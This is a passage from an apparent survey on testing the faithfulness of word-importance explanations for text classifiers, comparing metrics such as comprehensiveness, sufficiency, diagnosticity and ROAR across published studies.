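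On Movie Reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89. For random words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the unmodified classifier. The F1 score on complete reviews remained 92.4. The random words explained the predictions no better than before, so good scores are not enough to show that a rationale is faithful. The trick requires modifying the classifier, which neither per-text selection nor beam search does. But a developer who trains a model to do well on these measures could unintentionally produce a milder version of the same effect.

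Training can also make the scores more trustworthy. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked a random share of the words in half of each training batch so that the classifier learned to handle incomplete texts, then searched for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah did not study how incomplete texts affect the classifier. This method requires retraining the classifier, and the resulting explanations apply to the retrained version.

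Zhou and Shah prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people with a task, such as finding a false correlation or checking a model for unfairness. A search over word orders cannot optimise this directly. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of misleading highlights, described in the first section, also shows that usefulness differs from faithfulness. A test with planted evidence comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because the person running it knows something about the classifier independently of the scoring method.

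For most real texts there is no such knowledge, so the choice of measure has to depend on how the rationale will be used. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. One bank proposed choosing the reasons by their average contribution under a version of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues treat this selection rule as an implicit test of faithfulness, and find that the law and the purpose of the notice support some parts of the rule but not others. Per-text selection needs a similar justification. The effect of removing words is a sensible criterion for someone who wants to know what the prediction depended on, but someone who wants a short extract that supports the prediction by itself should select for sufficiency.

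## Testing the metrics against known answers

Faithfulness metrics are hard to test because experimenters usually don't know which words a classifier relied on, which is also why they need the metrics. One option is to compare a metric's scores for two explanations when one is almost certainly worse. Another, which takes more work, is to build a classifier so that the experimenters know in advance which words it relies on.

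### Real explanations against random ones

Chan and colleagues took the easier route. They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as the probability that F gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

diagnosticity of F = P(F scores u better than v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can be certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so the test uses pairs in which one very likely is. If the probability that this assumption is wrong is below ε, the estimate is provably off by less than ε.

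In each pair, the presumed worse explanation gives every word a random score. The presumed better one comes from one of six procedures, picked at random: LIME, word omission, gradients with a mean, gradients with a norm, integrated gradients with a mean, and integrated gradients with a norm. Chan and colleagues generated 8,000 pairs for each dataset and classifier. The table gives averages over SST, IMDb and AG News for BERT and for a small convolutional network (CNN), an older design.

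| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words return?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Fraction of words removed before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation between a word's score and the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
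| Label flip after removing the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

This metric's diagnosticity of 8.1% is far below the 50% expected from guessing because most pairs are ties, which count as failures to identify the better explanation. Ties are common because removing a single word seldom flips the label, so both explanations usually fail the test. If the random explanation won in 2% of pairs, the metric would separate the two explanations in about 10% of pairs and be right in about 80% of those. Counting each tie as half a success would then raise its diagnosticity to about 53%. The metric is therefore nearly useless for a single text, but it could still separate two scoring methods over thousands of texts.

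Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few runs of the classifier. Their evidence is good grounds for dropping the one-word label flip as a way to judge single explanations. It is much weaker grounds for choosing which metric to trust when two serious scoring methods disagree, because a metric could always separate both LIME and scaled attention from random scores and still be wrong about which of the two is better.

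It is also unclear how high a perfect metric would score. Two of the six procedures take the mean of a gradient, and Atanasova and colleagues found that a mean can do no better than random scores. If the explanations from these two procedures were no better than random, even a perfect metric would score only about 83%, because it could do no better than chance on a third of the pairs.

Zhou and Shah found that random scores came first on a metric closely related to monotonicity. Their metric uses only the ranks of the words, while Chan and colleagues' version uses the scores themselves. Random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real scoring methods often produce a few large values and many small ones, so some of the 73.3% may come from how the scores are distributed and not from which words received them. Shuffling each method's real scores among the words would be a better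 control than drawing new random numbers.

### Metrics that resemble the methods they test

All six metrics remove words, as LIME and word omission do, so they may favour these two methods. An average over six procedures doesn't show how large any such bias is.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested for this kind of favouritism. They point out that a removal metric is itself a scoring method, as the overlap between comprehensiveness and word omission shows. They applied three scoring methods to a BERT sentiment classifier and varied how the metric removes words:

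| Scoring method | How it removes words | Metric deletes words | Metric substitutes likely words | Metric pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word omission | Deletes the word | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | Substitutes words that BERT considers likely | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | Replaces the rest of the text with padding | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Higher is better in every column, and each method comes first when the metric removes words in the way the method does. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such metrics to compare scoring methods, which seems too strong. Word omission and Marg differ by only 0.013 when the metric substitutes words, and HEDGE came first only after the researchers designed a metric to suit it. The experiment is a good reason to ignore small differences and to be suspicious when the same paper introduces both a scoring method and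 the metric on which it scores best.

### Planting the evidence

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers to depend on words that the researchers had inserted. They used three datasets: SST, IMDb and a collection of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

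- **Single token:** one token means "negative" and another means "positive".
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues made training examples by copying texts, inserting the shortcut's tokens at random positions and setting the labels according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

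Tests confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On new texts with inserted tokens, every classifier was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original data were 50% accurate. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. The inserted tokens must therefore decide the prediction, so a faithful scoring method should rank them first.

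For SST, the table shows the share of inserted tokens that each method ranked first for the single token and in the top two for the others.

| Scoring method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
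| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The norm of the gradient, about the simplest method available, worked best for BERT. It also did well on the longer IMDb reviews, where its lowest result was 0.87. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Input times gradient gave good results for the LSTM but poor ones for BERT. Even within one network, a method that found the single-token shortcut did not always find the other shortcuts. On IMDb, the result of input times gradient for the LSTM fell from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context.

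Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. With BERT and the single token in Wikipedia comments, increasing LIME's samples from 100 to 1,000 raised the share of texts in which it found the token from 67% to 98%. For integrated gradients, changing the baseline made a large difference, but increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 did not.

For BERT and the single token, the mean of the gradient ranked the token first in 41% of SST sentences, but the token's average rank was 12. Its average rank in the remaining sentences must therefore have been about 20th, which is last in a sentence of average length. The mean apparently detects that the token matters but gets the sign of its effect right less than half the time. This supports the doubt about diagnosticity, because Chan and colleagues assumed that such explanations were better than random ones.

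### Do planted words resemble ordinary evidence?

Some real classifiers depend on shortcuts like these. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The number 3 alone would mean little, so the rating is a naturally occurring example of tokens that matter only together and in order. For a developer looking for such faults, the planted test closely matches the intended use.

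Evidence in ordinary text is usually mixed and spread over several words. In the film review from the first section, "superb" and "moved" support the prediction, "drags" counts against it, and none of the three determines it alone. A method that finds one decisive token may do badly at ranking ten words that each contribute a little. Invented tokens are also unusual because they appear in the classifier's training data only as part of the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts might give different results, and they trained each classifier only once.

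Zhou and Shah's planted tests suggest that such details matter. They inserted ordinary words such as "terrible" and "excellent" and used a RoBERTa classifier. When only one class received a planted word, LIME, SHAP and word omission always ranked it first, but the gradient norm did so in just 51% of texts. The difference from the results with invented tokens in BERT may come from the network, the words or the one-sided design. A scoring method that finds invented tokens in BERT therefore won't necessarily find other planted evidence.

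### What the planted answer says about a metric

Planted evidence tests scoring methods directly, but it can also test a metric. One would compute the metric for the planted rationale and check whether it scores well. Neither study did this, but one can roughly predict the result from the design Bastings and colleagues used.

In the two balanced review datasets, about half of the "positive" tokens are in reviews that were already positive. Removing the token from one of these reviews leaves an ordinary positive review, which the classifier still labels as positive. Its confidence would barely fall, so the comprehensiveness of the correct rationale would be close to zero. Sufficiency should be good if the classifier's output is the same for the token alone as for the token in a review.

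This is the same problem as in the "dull or boring" example, but here the answer is known. Bastings and colleagues also made test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label. Removing the token from those texts should reverse the prediction, so the same kind of rationale would score very high on comprehensiveness. The classifier follows the token in both cases, and only the rest of the text differs.

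Zhou and Shah's random labels avoid this problem. However, in one of their planted tests, the norm of the gradient did about as well as LIME, despite its much lower comprehensiveness. This mismatch is suggestive but not decisive, because the two results come from different classifiers. Computing comprehensiveness and the planted test on the same classifier, then checking whether they rank the scoring methods in the same order, would be more informative.

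### Texts that change the prediction

Planting evidence requires retraining the classifier. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose a test that leaves it unchanged. They search for an adversarial example, a text that closely resembles the original but gets a different prediction. They argue that the classifier must have reasoned differently about the two texts, so a faithful explanation should differ too. Adversarial sensitivity is the average distance between the two explanations:

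distance = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

Here τ is a rank correlation that can handle texts with different numbers of tokens. The distance is 0 if the two rankings are identical, about 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Manna and Sett made their adversarial examples by replacing words with near-synonyms, altering characters, or changing details such as names and numbers. They kept an example only if the classifier gave the new prediction a probability of at least 70%. These are some of their results for BERT on SST:

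| Scoring method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Raw sufficiency (lower is better) | Distance, near-synonyms | Distance, names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Input times gradient | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
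| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

LIME and SHAP score well on every metric. Plain gradients have moderate comprehensiveness but the lowest adversarial sensitivity, and input times gradient shows the opposite pattern. Manna and Sett emphasise such conflicts, but in their combined rankings of the six methods, the removal metrics and adversarial sensitivity order 11 of the 15 pairs the same way.

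The large distances may come from scores changing sign rather than from a change in the classifier's reasoning. With two classes, anything that raises the probability of "positive" lowers that of "negative" by the same amount. When the prediction flips, signed scores for the new class are roughly the old scores with their signs reversed, so the ranking reverses even if the classifier treats every word as before. Unsigned scores, such as norms, would stay almost the same. This would explain the distances of 0.86 for input times gradient and 0.04 for plain gradients, if the plain gradient scores were unsigned, as they usually are. It also fits the results for AG News, where having four classes weakens the effect and LIME's distance for names and numbers was only 0.68.

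It is doubtful that faithfulness requires high sensitivity, although Manna and Sett present it as a necessary but not sufficient condition. If misspelling "superb" flips the prediction, a faithful explanation could rank that word first both before and after the change. Random scores would reach about 0.5 and easily beat plain gradients.

An older test assumes the reverse, that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. Ju and colleagues checked this with a select-then-predict classifier, which selects about 20% of the words and predicts from only those. They replaced up to 10% of the words in SST sentences with near-synonyms, searching for the replacements that most changed the selected words without changing the prediction. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the classifier selected none of the same words. An explanation that changes between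 similar texts may therefore reflect a real change in what the classifier used.

### Editing the model

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the assumption behind diagnosticity with an intervention on the model. Their "causal diagnosticity" applies to explanations that language models write in prose, not to extractive rationales. They edit the knowledge in one copy of a model so that it treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and in a second copy so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy but not to the second, so a good metric should score it better for the first.

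This is a harder test than beating random scores, because both explanations are sensible sentences that support the same answer. Zaman and Srivastava applied seven metrics to two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, on four tasks. No metric was better than chance for every task and model. The most reliable metric, which paraphrases the model's written reasoning and measures how much the answer changes, was significantly better than chance in five of eight cases.

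Ties were again a major problem. A metric that replaces the written reasoning with dots and records only whether the answer changes had a diagnosticity of 0.008 on the factual questions. When Zaman and Srivastava instead measured the change in the answer's probability, diagnosticity rose to 0.824. Together with the one-word label flip, this strongly supports using probability-based metrics to compare individual explanations.

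The known answer is correct only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did so for the factual questions, but in less than half of the cases for a task about capital cities. Poor results on that task may therefore reflect failed edits rather than bad metrics.

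A similar design would suit extractive rationales. One could train two classifiers to rely on different planted tokens and test them on texts that contain both. Each token would be the right rationale for one classifier and the wrong one for the other, which would be a much harder test of a metric than random scores are.

### When metrics answer different questions

All of these tests treat a disagreement between metrics as a sign that at least one is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that two metrics can also disagree because they test different claims. They prove it possible with a made-up model that gives a text of four words a score of 20. Removing the words one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of this output do best on three different measures:

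| Explanation | Scores for the four words | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in the classifier's score that an explanation predicts and the actual drop when the text changes. Here the only changes are removals of single words, and explanation A predicts their effects exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the words interact. Words 3 and 4 each largely make up for the absence of the other, as "dull" and "boring" do. Their separate effects add up to only 3, but removing both lowers the classifier's score by 19.

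Any two of these measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity ranks A above B, but sufficiency ranks B above A. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also order B and C differently. Every number in the table is exact, so better measurement would not remove these conflicts.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices. A metric needs a set of comparisons, meaning the altered texts on which to run the model. It needs an assessment, which determines what result counts in the explanation's favour. Finally, it needs an aggregation rule to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form, including the following:

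| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | A large fall is good | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small fall is good | None needed |
| AOPC | Texts without the highest-ranked words, at several lengths | A large fall is good | Mean |
| Infidelity | Texts with random changes | The fall should match the one the scores predict | Mean |
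| Faithfulness correlation | Texts without random sets of words | Pairs each fall with the total score of the removed words | Correlation |

On this view, the metrics are all based on the idea that an explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour. But a rationale such as "superb" and "moved" could mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between the metrics has to be justified by the explanation's intended use.

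A study of credit refusals shows that the purpose of an explanation can help determine which comparison to use. The bank's notice explains why it refused the applicant instead of approving them, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The bank's procedure allows this comparison, although its own example uses a much stronger applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues leave open what to do when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The bank's Shapley-based rule splits the 4 points equally, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either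 factor in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much the score falls when each is corrected alone doesn't work in general, because redundant factors, like "dull" and "boring", would then appear to have no effect.

The opposing view is that some metrics are better than others. Chan and colleagues, for example, advise always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. More recently, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that removal metrics can unfairly penalise some scoring methods because the amount of information lost varies between explanations. It corrects "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the expected loss.

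This view is right about faults that would matter for any use. A metric is poor for comparing individual explanations if it produces a tie nine times out of ten, or if its result depends on how much text a method deletes. Tests with known answers are good at exposing such faults, and improved metrics can remove them.

No single metric is best when two sound metrics test different claims. Comprehensiveness tests whether a rationale is necessary for a prediction, and sufficiency tests whether it is enough. For BERT, comprehensiveness has a diagnosticity three points higher than sufficiency, so it separates real explanations from random ones slightly more often. The choice between them still depends on which claim matters to the user. This is true even with planted evidence, since an inserted token can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it.

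Shanklin and colleagues therefore have the better argument about comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but choosing a metric to suit the use also creates a risk. Ju and colleagues could make any of three scoring methods rank first by changing the metric, and a researcher could just as easily pick a use that favours a preferred method. Researchers can guard against this by stating the use and the metric before they compute any scores.

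## What reduced text does to a classifier

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on how a classifier responds to texts that nobody would write. Without "acting", "superb" and "moved", the film review reads "The plot drags, but the is and the ending me". If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.94 to 0.40 on this text, the cause may be the missing praise or the broken sentence.

### The objection

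An input unlike the training data is called "out-of-distribution". The objection to removal tests has three steps:

1. Classifiers learn from complete texts, so reduced texts are out-of-distribution.
2. The training data do not settle what a classifier should predict for such inputs, so its predictions depend partly on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights.
3. A fall in probability may therefore come from these accidents and not from the loss of evidence.

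Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made this case with image classifiers. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant value, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on similarly damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, so its loss can't explain the collapse. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of unfamiliar input, though, because the new classifiers could learn to use evidence that the original one ignored.

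Pre-training typically hides 12 or 15% of tokens from BERT-type models, but ordinary fine-tuning hides none, and removal tests may hide nearly all. In their study of classifiers trained on partly masked texts, Madsen and colleagues also gave ordinary RoBERTa classifiers texts made up entirely of mask tokens. Only the length of the text remained, so a classifier should predict the most common class. The ordinary classifiers did worse than if they had always predicted that class, which is good evidence for the second step.

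Hase, Xie and Bansal give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking any word leaves a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in training. Two copies of the classifier might both give "superb" a positive probability of 0.98, but give the lone mask 0.90 and 0.20. The comprehensiveness of "superb" would then be 0.08 for one copy and 0.78 for the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. Normalising by the baseline input would give both a perfect score of 1, but only because the reduced text and the baseline are identical here.

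### Confidence on meaningless words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that models can stay confident on fragments that mean nothing to people. They repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score while the prediction stayed the same. Each of their three models took two inputs, and only a short text was reduced: a question about a passage, one sentence of a pair, or a question about an image.

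When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was shortened to "did", the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The raw sufficiency of "did" would be −0.13, an excellent score. Across the three tasks, only 1.5 to 2.3 words remained on average. People answering questions about passages had an F1 score of 32 out of 100 with the shortened questions, compared with 81 with the full ones.

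Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because training never teaches a model to lower its confidence when an input supports no answer. But a fragment that makes no sense to people is implausible, and it may still be faithful. The passage about Tesla offers few possible answers, so the model may have needed hardly any of the question. In that case, the near-perfect sufficiency would correctly reflect that the other words were unnecessary, but "did" would not be the reason for the answer either. Comparing the model's confidence on "did" with its confidence on an empty question would test this.

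Accidents of training also can't explain everything. When Feng and colleagues gave shortened sentences from SNLI, the dataset behind E-SNLI, to a differently designed model, it matched the original model's prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance with three classes. Some of the apparently meaningless words probably provide weak evidence for a class, which both models learned from the dataset.

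To fix this, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be as uncertain as possible on the shortened texts while still answering complete ones correctly. The Tesla question then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, and accuracy on complete texts hardly changed. Training on randomly shortened texts instead did not help.

### Ways of removing a word

Hase and colleagues compared five of the ways researchers remove words from a text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST and SNLI, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy should come from the method.

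| Method | What happens to a removed word | Accuracy on the reduced texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A mask token takes its place | Among the two best |
| Attention mask | Other tokens can no longer take in information from it | Among the two best |
| Deletion | It disappears and the remaining words close up | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST) |
| Zero embedding | Its vector becomes all zeros | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST) |
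| Averaging over replacements | A language model fills the gap in many ways, and the predictions are weighted by how likely each filling is | Often more than 10 points below the best |

Hase and colleagues treat higher accuracy as a sign that the reduced texts are more like the classifier's training data. They recommend the mask token or the attention mask for classifiers without special training.

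Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange a text looks to the classifier. The last method's texts contain no gaps and should look the most natural, but the classifier was least accurate on them, probably because the fillings bring in new evidence. Suppose the language model completes "The acting is ___" with "good" 60% of the time and "bad" 40% of the time, and the classifier gives these sentences positive probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The average is 0.59, which mostly reflects the language model's guesses. The methods also differ in what they reveal about the original text, since mask tokens show how many words are missing and where, but deletion does not.

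Researchers have not settled on one way to remove tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) changes the attention mask because deletion would shift the positions of the remaining tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, replaces question tokens with the padding token, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces important tokens with whitespace. These differences make scores hard to compare across studies, even when the measure has the same name.

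### Scattered gaps and missing spans

Removing a contiguous rationale may disturb a classifier differently from removing a top-k rationale. Deleting "acting is superb" from the film review leaves one awkward join, between "the" and "and", while deleting "acting", "superb" and "moved" leaves three. When the classifier is given only the rationale, the contiguous rationale is an ordinary phrase, but the top-k rationale is a list of disconnected words.

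In Chrysostomou and Aletras's comparison, contiguous rationales had better sufficiency but worse comprehensiveness than top-k ones on most of the datasets. This could be because the classifier works well on phrases but badly on broken sentences. That would produce the same pattern even without redundant evidence, and neither difference would then reflect faithfulness.

Mask tokens might have the opposite effect. BERT's pre-training hides tokens scattered through a text, so a long run of masks may be less familiar than isolated ones. Hase and colleagues removed only scattered tokens, so their experiment can't show whether this is true.

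Removing random spans, then the same number of random scattered words, and comparing the results would only begin to separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of lost evidence, because a span can take out all the evidence in one clause while scattered gaps leave part of every clause. Repeating the test on a classifier trained to handle both kinds of gap would help. If the difference between spans and scattered words shrank, unfamiliarity probably caused some of it.

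### What a fall in probability means for one classifier

Hase and colleagues reject the usual form of the objection. They argue that when a single trained classifier loses confidence in its prediction, the cause is clearly the replacement of the words. Training on reduced texts might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different classifier.

Replacing "superb" with a mask token causes the fall in probability, but the fall is the joint effect of removing the word and adding an unusual token. If deletion, masking and zero embeddings produce three different falls in the same classifier, it is unclear which of them, if any, is the effect of losing the word.

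Hase and colleagues argue against using unfamiliar inputs because of what people expect from an explanation. They suggest that people take an explanation to show how the model has learned to treat words as evidence. The random starting weights and the designer's technical settings should then matter only through what the model learns from the data. On inputs unlike anything in training, these factors affect the scores directly, so the explanation conveys something other than what people think it does. They call this "social misalignment", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

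The argument is persuasive for a user who wants to know why a classifier labelled a review positive. It is weaker for a developer who wants to know how a deployed classifier handles damaged texts, because the developer's question is about the unfamiliar inputs themselves. Hase and colleagues also do not test their assumption about what people expect.

Anyone who can't retrain a classifier can still compare each rationale with random ones of the same type and length. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommended random scores as a baseline for unfamiliar reviews. The same comparison also controls for damage to the text, but only partly, because removing a verb may disturb a sentence more than removing an article.

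### Training on reduced texts

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the classifier on reduced texts too. For each text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method almost stopped mattering.

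Training a classifier on fragments with their labels differs from the remedy of Feng and colleagues, who trained models to be uncertain about fragments. The classifier should learn how often each fragment accompanies each class. If 80% of the reviews containing a fragment are positive, the correct probability is 0.80. Forcing it towards 0.50 would hide weak but real evidence.

Hase and colleagues then compared ways of finding rationales on both ordinary and retrained BERT classifiers. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Parallel local search runs ten searches that each start from a random set, try small changes and keep only improvements. Each method could use the same number of passes through the classifier, typically 1,000 per rationale. The table gives results in percentage points for SNLI and for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages.

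| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary (lower is better) | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| SNLI, parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
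| BoolQ, random search | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| BoolQ, parallel local search | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME had worse sufficiency than random search in nine of ten comparisons. The searches score well partly because they optimise the metric directly. But the success of random search also shows that a rationale with excellent sufficiency can be found just by trying enough random sets of words.

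On SNLI, such lucky sets were much harder to find after retraining. The sufficiency of the best random rationales rose from −1.54 to 15.38. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the measures easier to optimise, because some set of words will push the classifier's confidence close to 0 or 1.

Their explanation fits the change in sufficiency on SNLI, but the change in comprehensiveness may have another cause. A classifier trained on fragments should be better at using whatever evidence is left. Removing a rationale would then lower its confidence less, even if the ordinary classifier's larger drop did reflect reliance on the rationale. The lower comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ may therefore come partly from a change in what the classifier relies on.

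### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It scores the parts of each input, replaces the highest-scored parts in both the training and test data, and trains a new classifier on the altered training data. If the new classifier does worse than one trained with randomly chosen parts replaced, the scores probably identified useful information.

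A small artificial dataset shows the benefit of retraining. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information about the label, and Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 useless ones first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. On real images, simple gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random scores under ROAR.

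Redundant evidence is a problem for ROAR, as it is for comprehensiveness. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", removing "great" leaves "liked", so a retrained classifier can still identify the sentiment. Madsen, Meade and colleagues therefore remove words in stages in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, rescore the tokens with the new classifier, and mask another 10%. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly.

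Their summary score is the area between the performance curves for random and chosen removal, as a percentage of the largest area possible if performance can't fall below its level with everything masked. A negative score is worse than random. The table shows results for a BiLSTM with attention and for RoBERTa:

| Scoring method | SNLI, BiLSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | IMDb, BiLSTM | IMDb, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
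| Attention | 36.5 | not tested | 29.8 | not tested |
| Gradient, norm | 18.7 | 50.7 | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| Input times gradient | −10.7 | 41.0 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

No method was best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, integrated gradients had the highest score for RoBERTa and the lowest for the BiLSTM. Attention was among the better methods for the BiLSTM on every dataset except SST. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence against attention, because retraining, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simpler classifier, shows which words are useful for the task, not which ones the original classifier used.

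Removing words can also leak the label. If a scoring method picks out "bad" in negative reviews, masking it there leaves the word mainly in positive ones. The new classifier can then treat "bad" as a sign of a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. They also acknowledge that their test evaluates a type of model on a task, not one particular trained classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras left the test out of their study of unfamiliar reviews because it requires retraining.

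In work on images, several studies criticised ROAR for filling every gap with the same fixed value, and one of them proposed a successor called ROAD (Remove and Debias), according to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024). Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing an importance map without consulting the model or data can often improve its ROAR score, even though such processing can't add information about the model. Blurrier maps tended to score better, and ROAD showed the same pattern. The equivalent for text would be to spread each word's score over its neighbours, which would make top-k rationales more like spans, but the image experiments don't show whether this would also improve scores for text.

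EVAL-X, another successor, trains one separate classifier on inputs with random parts missing and uses it for all the tests. This avoids retraining for every scoring method, but Hase and colleagues object that the separate classifier may not behave like the one being explained.

### Masking during fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masked fine-tuning resembles Hase and colleagues' solution but covers every degree of removal, because the masking rate for a text can be anything from 0 to 100%. The test then uses the same classifier that makes the predictions. The masks in training are random, so they don't leak the label as they can in ROAR.

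On 16 datasets, RoBERTa classifiers trained in this way performed as well as ordinary classifiers on complete texts, but they needed about twice as many passes through the training data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial reasoning tasks.

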